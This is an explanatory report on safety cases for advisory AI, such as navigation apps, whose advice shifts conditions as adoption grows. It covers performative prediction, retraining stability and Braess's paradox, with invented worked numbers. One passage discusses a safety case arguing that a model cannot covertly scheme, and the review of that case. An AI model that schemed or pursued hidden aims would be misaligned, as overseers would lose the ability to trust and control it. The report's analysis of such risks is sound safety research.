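# Safety cases for advisory AI that changes the conditions it was tested in

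## What a safety case is and what it assumes about its surroundings

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government researchers have tried to apply the method to AI. Advisory AI produces recommendations, forecasts or warnings for others to act on. It fits the method badly because, once enough people act on its advice, the environment may differ from the one in which the developer tested it.

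A traffic tip is the simplest example. A driver who hears of an empty side road saves time by taking it, but if every driver in the queue hears the same tip, the side road fills up. Something similar happened near Denver in June 2019, when a crash held up traffic on the road to the airport and Google Maps offered a detour. One driver said the detour was supposed to cut the trip from 43 minutes to 23, Fox News (2019) reported. It ran along a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. Some cars could not get through, and about 100 others were trapped behind them, according to CBS News' *Google Maps Mishap*. Mud was the immediate cause, and a single car sent that way might have got stuck too. But the length of the queue presumably depended on how many drivers had received the same suggestion within a short time.

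### The parts of a safety case

A widely cited definition from a UK defence standard describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in "a specific operating environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition. A safety case is therefore always tied to a setting and may not hold in a different one.

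The reasoning in a safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments, as defined in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot do X". Evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the case must state the conditions under which the argument is valid. The operating context states these conditions, including any assumptions. Assumptions are statements that the writer accepts for the purposes of the argument without proving them.

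A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", which doesn't hold if the drone meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The paper lists wrong assumptions and gaps in the stated context among the usual sources. Someone who finds a defeater has to rebut it, narrow the claim, or record the doubt that remains.

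The table applies these terms to an invented navigation app, with invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The app's detours do not make travel in the city slower or more dangerous. |
| Argument | Drivers who take the detours arrive sooner and crash no more often, so offering detours to everyone does no harm. |
| Evidence | In an eight-week trial, 2,000 of the city's 400,000 drivers received detours. They arrived four minutes earlier on average and had no more crashes than before. |
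| Operating context | Paved public roads, ordinary weather, the version of the app used in the trial. Assumption: the detour roads will be about as empty after release as they were during the trial. |
| Defeater | Unless so many drivers take a detour that it fills up. |

Even if the trial in this example were flawless, the defeater would still apply, because the problem is the inference from 2,000 drivers to everyone. The evidence also comes only from people who had the app, though the claim is about all travel in the city.

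### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Under a new approach to regulation, the regulator would set goals and the operator would have to show how it met them. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules fall behind the technology. Habli and colleagues recount how other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation,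 a type of diagram that links claims to their evidence.

According to Lee and colleagues, safety cases in these industries could rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. The designer of a cooling system can also count on water behaving the same way however many plants copy the design.

The method reached AI largely through the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models and that made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. The definition in its *Safety cases at AISI* again includes the setting, since the developer has to show safety "within a particular training or deployment context". Also in 2024, Buhl and colleagues made the general proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. In *How can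 safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute wrote that they could not yet produce full and correct safety cases, and they listed how far evaluations generalise among the open problems.

Most of this work concerns dangerous capabilities. The 2024 proposal includes a sample case that aims to keep the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Its sample assumptions cover improvements in the model. They allow for a year of expected improvement from prompting and from the software around the model, plus some further training, and the developer must write a new case once those allowances run out. In the same sample, anyone with a free online account can use the model, so the case limits capability but not the number of people who act on the output. That is reasonable for this risk, since a single malicious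 user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a traffic jam requires thousands of well-meaning users.

Two criticisms of frontier safety cases come from established safety engineering. Habli and colleagues object that these cases examine capability in isolation from any particular deployment. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) alternative places the argument about the model inside a larger argument about the system and its social setting. The system argument must cover behaviour both within and outside the defined operating context. Feakins and colleagues object that much of the frontier work justifies a system at the moment of release, whereas a safety case in aerospace or defence runs from the start of development to decommissioning. This matters a great deal for advisory AI, because most of its adoption comes after release. Few studies in the wider literature cover this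 stage either. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions that follow from it.

### Advisory AI

Advisory AI is any system whose output is a recommendation, forecast or warning that a person or another program may act on. Examples include navigation apps, product and video recommenders, tools that suggest prices or trades, chat assistants, and AI agents that act on information they share with other agents.

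People decide what to do with the system's advice, so its effect depends on how many follow it, how quickly they do so, and what they would have done without it. The adoption share measures the first of these as the fraction of decisions about a shared resource or market that follow the system's advice. In the invented trial, it was at most 0.5%, or one driver in 200. Testing the output alone, however thoroughly, does not measure the adoption share.

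The advice may also harm people who never saw it, which economists call an externality. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the fire authorities. One hazard is a missed fire, so the system is required to identify 95% of active fires in its images and to place each within 200 metres of its true location. Another is a false alarm, which may send crews to a fire that does not exist while a real one burns elsewhere. This would harm the people near the real fire, who may have no connection with the alert. The system must therefore produce no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. This requirement does not limit how many crews respond to each false alert, which depends on how many authorities rely on the system.

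A similar gap between users and everyone else appears in simulated traffic. *AgenticMobility* (2026) compares several set-ups in which language models play the travellers. Adding a manager agent produced the shortest times on the trips the researchers targeted, but average daily car time per person was lowest without the manager. Anyone who measured only the targeted trips would have picked the manager. Results from one simulation platform are weak evidence about real cities, but they show that the two measures can disagree.

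Finally, each piece of advice can be correct while the combined effect is harmful. Ordinary testing is least likely to catch this property, because an evaluator who checks recommendations one by one will mark them all as right. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) simulates 50 commuters choosing between two identical roads. When 47 take one road and 3 take the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and any one of the 47 who switched alone would need only 26.4. Switching is therefore good advice for each of them, but if all 47 follow it at once, the jam moves to the other road.

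Real navigation services already operate at a scale where this matters. In an experiment published in June 2026, Google researchers used Google Maps to reroute a small portion of drivers in 10 US cities to spread traffic more evenly, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). The experiment makes sense only if one app's advice can noticeably change a city's traffic.

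### The fixed-environment premise

A developer usually collects evidence one user at a time, while few people have the product, and then assumes that the evidence is valid at any adoption share. This assumption is called the fixed-environment premise. It may appear explicitly in the operating context, as in the table above, but probably more often nobody writes it down because it was true during the trial.

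For some advisory systems, a safety case can safely assume that using the system will not change the conditions it was tested in. Habli and colleagues report on a system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers ran it on past patient cases and counted abrupt changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of cases. The first version of the system recommended them in 35%, and a corrected version in 8%. Gathering evidence one patient at a time is right for this hazard because the dose one patient receives does not alter how the next patient's body responds, however many hospitals use the system. Roads, markets and fire brigades are different because their users share a limited supply.

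*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that every safety case contains simplifications that are not literally true, and that the case should identify them and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The assumption that the environment is fixed is true enough for deciding whether to let 2,000 drivers try an app, but it may be badly wrong for deciding whether to install the app in every new car. The paper also suggests asking whether a case is coherent only because its system boundary is too narrow. For a navigation app, the most likely mistake is to include the app and its users but leave out the other people on the road.

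Robotics has a similar premise. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists "Pilot evidence describes fleet operation" among the assumptions that developers must check again once robots are in use. In that account, some earlier findings still hold when deployment begins, but developers cannot assume that any of them will stay valid without further checks.

Published AI safety cases can be vague about the environment they assume. Google DeepMind released one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The case covered "internal deployment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that this might mean a few teams or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees. The reviewers recommend that developers provide a model of the environment, justify how long the case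 stays valid, and state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. Although the review concerned scheming rather than popular advice, a case that leaves the number of users uncertain by several orders of magnitude could not support a claim about adoption either.

A safety case can also go out of date for more familiar reasons. One is a change to the underlying model. Many applications run on a model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues note that the application's owner may have no control over its updates. Another is outside change, which would have happened whether or not the system existed, such as a new bridge, a recession, or rain on a dirt road. An induced shift, by contrast, is a change in the environment or data that the system's own use has caused. In the Denver episode, the rain was an outside change and the line of cars was at least partly induced.

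What a developer can do depends on the kind of change. After a model update, the developer can repeat the tests on the new version. After an outside change, new maps or new data may be enough. An induced shift can occur without any change to the model, so freezing the version does not protect against it. Repeating the original trial in a second city, again with one driver in 200, would give the same reassuring result.

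## How a test result can stop holding as more people follow the advice

The risk of an advisory system, R(θ, a), depends on the model and on how many people act on its output. Here θ (theta) is the model with all its settings, a is the adoption share, and R is the average harm or loss to everyone the advice affects, including people who never use the product. A pilot measures R when a is close to zero, but the safety claim is about R at the share the product reaches after release, which might be 30% or 80%. Under the fixed-environment premise, the two values are the same.

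Enlarging the trial does little to close this gap. If the developer of the hypothetical navigation app doubled the trial from 2,000 drivers to 4,000, the margin of error would shrink by almost a third, but the adoption share would rise only from 0.5% to 1%. Running the trial longer would not change the share.

### Two roads and one tip

In this example with made-up numbers, two identical roads, A and B, lead from a suburb to a city. The trip on either road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers who take that road. Out of habit, 70% of drivers take A. An app then tells its users to take B. All users follow the advice, everyone else keeps to their usual road, and the same share of each road's regular drivers use the app.

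| Adoption share | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Mean over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 44 | 66.4 |
| 0.5% (pilot) | 75.7 | 44.3 | 66.2 |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4/7 (about 57%) | 44 | 76 | 66.4 |
| 100% | 20 (empty) | 100 | 100 |

The tip helps at first. At 2/7 adoption the roads take equally long, which is an equilibrium in traffic theory because no driver gains by switching. Beyond that point B is the slower road, so the tip is wrong for the people who follow it. At 4/7 adoption the average trip takes as long as it did without the app, and at full adoption it takes half an hour longer. Even at the best adoption level, drivers who had always used B lose 16 minutes.

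The mean time is 66.4 − 44.8a + 78.4a² minutes. In the pilot, the middle term cuts the average driver's trip by about 13 seconds, while the squared term adds about a tenth of a second, too little to notice. A developer who extrapolated the pilot's result linearly would expect a mean trip of about 22 minutes at full adoption, but the true figure is 100. Comparing users with non-users would make the advice look even better, because users take 44 minutes while the average driver takes 66.

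Updating the tip may not help. Suppose the app recommends whichever road was faster yesterday, and half of all drivers follow it. When the tip is B, the mean trip takes 63.6 minutes, but B becomes the slower road. The next day the app recommends A, 85% of drivers take it, and the mean rises to 79.6 minutes. The tip then switches back to B. The two-day average is 71.6 minutes, worse than with no app, even though each tip was correct according to the latest data. The app could hold both roads at 60 minutes by sending 70% of its users to B and the rest to A. But to find that split, the developer would need to know what share of drivers use the app and which road the others will take.

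### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The tip "take B" contains a forecast that B will be faster. Once more than 2/7 of drivers follow the tip, B is no longer faster, so the forecast is self-defeating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, which means that acting on it makes it come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

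Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to catch than self-defeating ones because they look like successes rather than errors. The simulations in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) compare ordinary training with a method that accounts for the model's own influence. When that influence was strong, the second method reached an accuracy of up to 100% by predicting labels that the model's own deployment made certain. High accuracy after release is therefore poor evidence that an advisory system is doing no harm.

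Economists have known of this problem for a century. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. They distinguished private forecasts, which nobody acts on, from public ones, and showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

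The two-road tip fails this condition because it can only name road A or road B. If more than 2/7 of drivers follow the tip, it turns out to be wrong whichever road it names.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning with an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*. Predictions are performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, written D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

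PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with data z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The basic map doesn't include adoption, a, as a separate variable, but adding it gives D(θ, a). A pilot then draws its data from D(θ, 0.005).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back. The two properties differ because the test for stability compares all models on the same data, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data that model would produce.

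Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining, so it matters whether repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point, and β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero when this factor is below 1. If the factor is 1 or more, or if the loss lacks the required shape, retraining can fail to converge.

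Perdomo and colleagues also ran a credit-scoring simulation in which loan applicants changed their financial details to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly.

### Where retraining tips over

A linear example, again with invented numbers, shows what adoption does to this condition. An app forecasts the delay at a bridge. If nobody saw the forecast, the delay would be 30 minutes. Because some drivers see it and stay away, the actual delay is

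delay = 30 − 1.5 × a × forecast

Each week the developer sets the new forecast equal to last week's delay. In a pilot with 0.5% adoption, a forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 29.8 minutes, so the forecast looks accurate. At 40% adoption, the same forecast leads to a delay of only 12 minutes. Retraining can correct this error, because each round multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable value, 18.75 minutes, by −0.6. The forecast alternates above and below that value, getting closer each week until it settles there.

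At 80% adoption the multiplier is −1.2. The stable forecast is about 13.6 minutes, but retraining moves the forecast away from that value. An initial error of one minute becomes 1.2 minutes in the other direction after one round, 1.4 minutes in the original direction after two, and more than six minutes after ten. In reality the swings would eventually stop growing, since a delay cannot fall below zero.

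The dividing line is at an adoption share of 2/3, where 1.5 × a equals 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so this is the condition of Perdomo and colleagues with ε = 1.5a. A product that grows from 60% to 70% adoption crosses the line even if the code, the training routine and the drivers' habits stay the same. A safety case that relied on "we retrain weekly" would then stop being sound.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

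Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" in this theory means minimizing the forecaster's loss, so an optimal forecast can be distorted.

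A stable model can also have the worst possible performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to such a model. In one version, the model has a single setting θ between −1 and 1, the data take the value 0.75θ, and retraining sets the new θ equal to the data. Starting at 1, θ moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards 0. Each new θ is the best one for the current data, but the performative risk, −0.25θ² (lower is better), rises with every retraining, from −0.25 towards its worst value of 0.

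This happens even though the example meets the condition for convergence. Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but Miller and colleagues show that the limit can be too loose to rule anything out, as it is in this example.

Some problems have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a forecast between 0 and 1 where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, much like the app that sends half the city to a different road each day.

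A developer can easily check stability after release by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to certify. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the developer would have to compare the model with every alternative, each tested on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. A model can therefore pass the retraining check and still be a bad one.

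### Learning, steering and performative power

A firm can lower its performative risk either by fitting its model better to people as they are or by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls the first learning and the second steering. The 83% forecast for the coin is an example of steering. A new model's performative risk is its risk on today's data plus the change in risk from moving the data, and steering acts on that change.

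How far a firm can steer depends on its performative power. Hardt and colleagues define this as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) is a person's data now and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. In the two-road example, the distance is 1 if a driver changes road and 0 otherwise. The app's strongest action is to recommend B, which moves 70% of its users, so its power is 0.7a. That is 0.35% of drivers in the pilot, 20% at the best adoption share and 70% at full adoption.

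Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits the gain from steering. If power is low, a firm can do little better than train on the data it has. Low power would therefore be a good reason to accept the fixed-environment premise, and a developer can study power without modelling the whole market. However, a safety case needs an upper bound on power, and measuring the effect of any one action gives only a lower bound, because power is a maximum over all possible actions. If an experiment shows that one change to a recommender shifts viewing by 5%, power is at least that large, but it could be larger.

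The effect on a road depends on the share of drivers following the same advice, whatever its source. Suppose five navigation apps each serve a fifth of drivers and all recommend B. If each moves 14% of all drivers, together they move 70%. Competition can therefore reduce each firm's power without reducing the combined effect. In the theoretical model of Hardt and colleagues, a monopolist has the most power, and two firms with perfectly interchangeable services can have none.

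The same problem arises with retraining. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes an earlier condition for several providers who retrain at once. Each provider has a factor εβ/γ, and the square root of the sum of the squared factors must be below 1. Five providers with a factor of 0.5 would each meet the condition alone, but together they reach 1.12, so the guarantee no longer applies.

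### Outside change and new users

In the 2020 theory, only the deployed model changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also allows for outside change. A fraction α of the data comes from a source that the deployed model cannot influence, and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The condition for retraining then relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). If we read 1 − α as the adoption share, this condition gives the 2/3 threshold in the bridge example.

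Low adoption thus weakens the feedback loop, but the outside part, which the advice doesn't affect, may still change on its own. Lee and Zrnic tested this on credit data from 30,000 people, with simulated responses to the score. Retraining did better with a larger outside part when that part stayed fixed, but worse when it changed at random every round. A developer that retrains weekly may be responding to outside change if it has few users, or to changes it caused itself if it has many, and the retraining looks the same in both cases.

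In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how far results from existing users carry over to a whole population when both react to the predictions. In one example, which is close to the invented trial, a company tests a routing model on selected users in San Francisco and wants to know how large its error could be across the whole Bay Area. Their bounds depend on the response rate m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the number whose data change because of the predictions. The guarantee weakens as more people respond. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

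In the worst case considered, people in the sample make the predictions come true, but the wider population makes them fail. For example, San Francisco drivers trust the app and behave as it predicts, so the model looks excellent, and then drivers elsewhere react against it.

One illustration of the bounds uses records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Two weeks later, 1,816 of them, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30, on a scale where guessing by coin flip scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounted for 0.01 of that bound and people's responses for 0.29, so a larger sample would barely have lowered it. The bound is a worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller.

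Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, and that later rounds of the trial are more useful for estimating how strongly people react.

### When online learning settles the loop

The bridge forecast diverged at 80% adoption because each new forecast relied only on the latest week. If the developer instead sets each forecast to the average delay over all weeks so far, an initial error of one minute becomes 1.2 minutes in the other direction, then shrinks to 0.12 and 0.03. Drivers respond as strongly as before, but each new week changes the average less as data accumulates, so the swings get smaller.

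Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this for "no-regret" algorithms. These update a model step by step, and over a long run their average loss is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property for suitable losses, and so does gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps. If the developer picks at random among all the models the algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, and it gets closer to stable the longer the algorithm runs. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, and it extends to several competing providers. In the example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, pooling the data brings the forecast close to one half, which is also the optimum.

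This improves considerably on the 2020 condition, which rules out sudden jumps in people's behaviour even though such jumps are common. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a safety case, because the comparison in hindsight uses the data that the deployed models produced and leaves out what would have happened under different advice. Farina and Perdomo cite known cases where a stable solution has the highest possible risk. For example, an app whose advice jams a road every morning could still count as stable if it forecast the jam perfectly.

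Reaching stability also takes many releases. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers give a method that needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. They remark that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a model with 17 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula gives about 78 deployments if one ignores constants. That would take more than two years at that rate, and every deployment would affect real people. Large neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, and their losses lack the convex shape that the method requires.

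### What the theory does not supply

Performative risk is usually the deployer's own prediction error, so it includes harm to other people only if someone writes that harm into the loss function. At 40% adoption, the stable forecast for the bridge is accurate, but drivers who avoid the bridge cause delays elsewhere that the calculation leaves out. The risk R in a safety case has to include those delays.

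The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever was deployed before. If that were true, a developer could undo a new version's effect on the data by restoring the old one. Farina and Perdomo give music platforms as a counterexample, since listeners' behaviour depends on the whole history of recommendations. Their result covers such cases, but it does not show that withdrawing a model restores the old conditions.

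Above all, the developer does not know the full distribution map, because each deployment reveals the data for only one model at one adoption share. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who knew the map well enough to simulate it could train a nearly optimal model without deploying it. Otherwise the developer has to estimate the map, with some error. The experiments described above mostly assume how people respond instead of measuring it. Perdomo and colleagues, and Lee and Zrnic, use real credit data but a formula for how applicants react. When Rodemann and colleagues simulate a wider rollout, they assume that every job training succeeds. They call the exercise an illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable.

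The missing numbers can determine whether retraining is stable. In the bridge example, the response coefficient is 1.5, so retraining on the latest week's data becomes unstable above 2/3 adoption. With a coefficient of 3, it would become unstable above 1/3 adoption, and with 0.9, it would be stable at any level of adoption.

A small pilot is unlikely to show which of these cases holds. At 0.5% adoption, a coefficient of 1.5 shortens the delay by about 13 seconds. If delays at the bridge typically vary by five minutes from day to day, the average over 40 working days has a standard error of about 47 seconds.

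## Navigation apps and congestion

Traffic researchers can estimate some of the effects that a small pilot leaves out. They know roughly how a road slows down as it fills, so they can calculate or simulate what happens when 10%, 50% or all of a city's drivers follow the same kind of advice. Navigation apps usually help when few drivers use them, and in some simulated cities they still help when everyone does. In others, the gains level off as adoption rises, then shrink or turn into losses.

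### User equilibrium and system optimum

In 1952 John Wardrop described two ways drivers might spread over a road network. In a user equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker, so nobody can save time by switching. In a system optimum, the total travel time of all drivers is as low as possible. With the two identical roads in the previous section, every driver takes 60 minutes in both cases, but the two can produce different travel times when the roads are not identical.

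Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. In the user equilibrium, everyone takes the short road, which then also takes 60 minutes. In the system optimum, half of the drivers take the motorway, the other half need only 30 minutes on the short road, and the average is 45. Drivers won't keep to this arrangement on their own, because anyone on the motorway could save almost 30 minutes by switching. Each driver who switches slows everyone on the short road slightly, but this externality doesn't affect the driver's choice.

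An app that gives each user the fastest available route moves traffic towards the user equilibrium. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) simulate 27,500 vehicles an hour in Pasadena, where two city streets run parallel to the I-210 freeway. When nobody has an app, most drivers stay on the freeway, although the streets are much faster. As app use grows, travel times on the freeway and the streets converge, becoming equal when only about 17% of drivers use an app. Freeway traffic eases somewhat, but the extra cars end up on streets with traffic lights and stop signs that were not designed for such volumes.

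If travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is at most a third higher than the optimum. The motorway example reaches this limit (60 minutes against 45). Traffic on real roads slows more sharply near capacity, so the gap can be larger.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can make everyone's trip longer. A small network with invented numbers illustrates why.

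Each morning 3,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road. The southern route follows another wide road and then crosses another narrow bridge. Each wide road takes 35 minutes regardless of traffic, and each bridge takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 15 + 35 = 50 minutes.

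Then a two-minute link road opens from the far end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The first driver to try it needs 15 + 2 + 15 = 32 minutes. Others follow, and in the new equilibrium all 3,000 drivers cross both bridges, which takes 30 + 2 + 30 = 62 minutes. Nobody switches back to an old route, because that would take 65 minutes.

A navigation app can have the same effect without any construction. Suppose the link road was always there, but commuters didn't know about it until an app began recommending it. App users take the link, and everyone else still splits evenly between the old routes.

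| Adoption share | Minutes for users | Minutes for non-users | Mean over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5% (pilot) | 32.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 35 | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| 20% | 38 | 53 | 50 |
| 60% | 50 | 59 | 53.6 |
| 100% | 62 | – | 62 |

The average trip is shortest at 10% adoption, and above 20% it takes longer than it did before the app. Above 60%, even users are slower than they were before the app. Users are still faster than non-users at every adoption share, so comparing the two groups would be as misleading here as in the two-road example.

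Some real road closures fit the paradox. For example, traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. This is only suggestive, because some people stop driving when a road closes, which also eases congestion on the remaining roads.

### Learning about more roads

Drivers usually know different parts of a road network, and an app may show more roads to only some of them. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016; published in *Operations Research* in 2018) proves that a group of drivers can end up slower because it has learned about more roads.

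The example has five roads. Roads 1 and 2 lead to a town halfway to the destination, roads 3 and 4 continue from the town to the destination, and road 5 goes directly to the destination. In the table below, one unit of traffic in the original represents 1,000 drivers, and one unit of travel cost represents 20 minutes.

| Road | Minutes, with x thousand drivers on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10x |
| 2 | 15 + 20x |
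| 3 | 26.7x |
| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 20x |

A group of 3,250 drivers knows roads 2, 3 and 5. Another 1,000 drivers know roads 1, 4 and 5. At first, 750 drivers from the larger group go through the town and the other 2,500 take the direct road, while the smaller group uses roads 1 and 4. Every driver's trip takes 50 minutes.

Now an app tells the larger group about road 1. The first driver to combine it with road 3 arrives in about 30 minutes. Then 1,500 drivers do the same, and road 1 gets so crowded that the smaller group moves to the direct road, which many drivers in the larger group still use. In the new equilibrium every trip takes 55 minutes, five minutes longer than before, even for the drivers who received the information.

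Whether more information can slow down the group that receives it depends on the layout of the road network. This never happens, whatever the travel times on individual roads, if each route includes at least one stretch of road that no other route uses, or if the network consists of several such networks joined end to end. In any other layout, some combination of travel times and prior knowledge will produce the paradox. The example above has such a layout because every road on the four routes through the town is also part of another route.

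Acemoglu and colleagues note that few real networks have a safe layout, and they conclude that the paradox is difficult to rule out in practice. It may not be common, though, because the theorem only proves that some travel times would cause it in an unsafe layout, and a given city may not have those travel times. A developer could still use the result in a safety case, since an algorithm can check the layout quickly even for a large network. If a corridor passes, the developer has proof that the paradox can't occur there. If it fails, the paradox remains a possible defeater, and the developer needs traffic data to rebut it.

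Even a pass would cover only the drivers who receive the information. Other drivers may lose time when new traffic arrives on their usual road. The main theorem also assumes that all drivers share one origin and one destination, although the paper gives a sufficient condition for networks with several origins and destinations.

However, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between equilibrium and optimum is no greater when drivers differ in which roads they know than when all drivers know every road.

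### Queues and oscillations

The calculations so far leave out the maximum capacity of roads and the time traffic takes to respond when drivers change route.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) adds capacity limits to a model with two routes. One route is 0.875 km long and can carry 900 vehicles an hour, and the other is 1.35 km long and can carry 1,800. Drivers without the app keep to fixed habits, and a third of them take the short route. The model also varies compliance, which is how strongly app users respond to a difference in travel time.

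With 1,500 vehicles an hour and high compliance, total travel time is lowest at an adoption share of 27.5%. Travel times become equal at about 30%, and further adoption changes nothing. According to the model's formulas, the average trip takes 7.0 minutes without the app and 6.3 minutes at the best share, and total travel time at full adoption is less than 0.1% above the minimum.

In heavier traffic of 2,100 vehicles an hour, the short route reaches capacity at an adoption share of about 15% if compliance is high. At the lowest compliance level tested, it does so only when nearly all drivers use the app. The two routes together could carry 2,700 vehicles an hour, but the app keeps recommending the short route while a queue builds up at its entrance. This is because the app compares only travel times on the routes themselves, and the short route remains quicker for drivers already on it.

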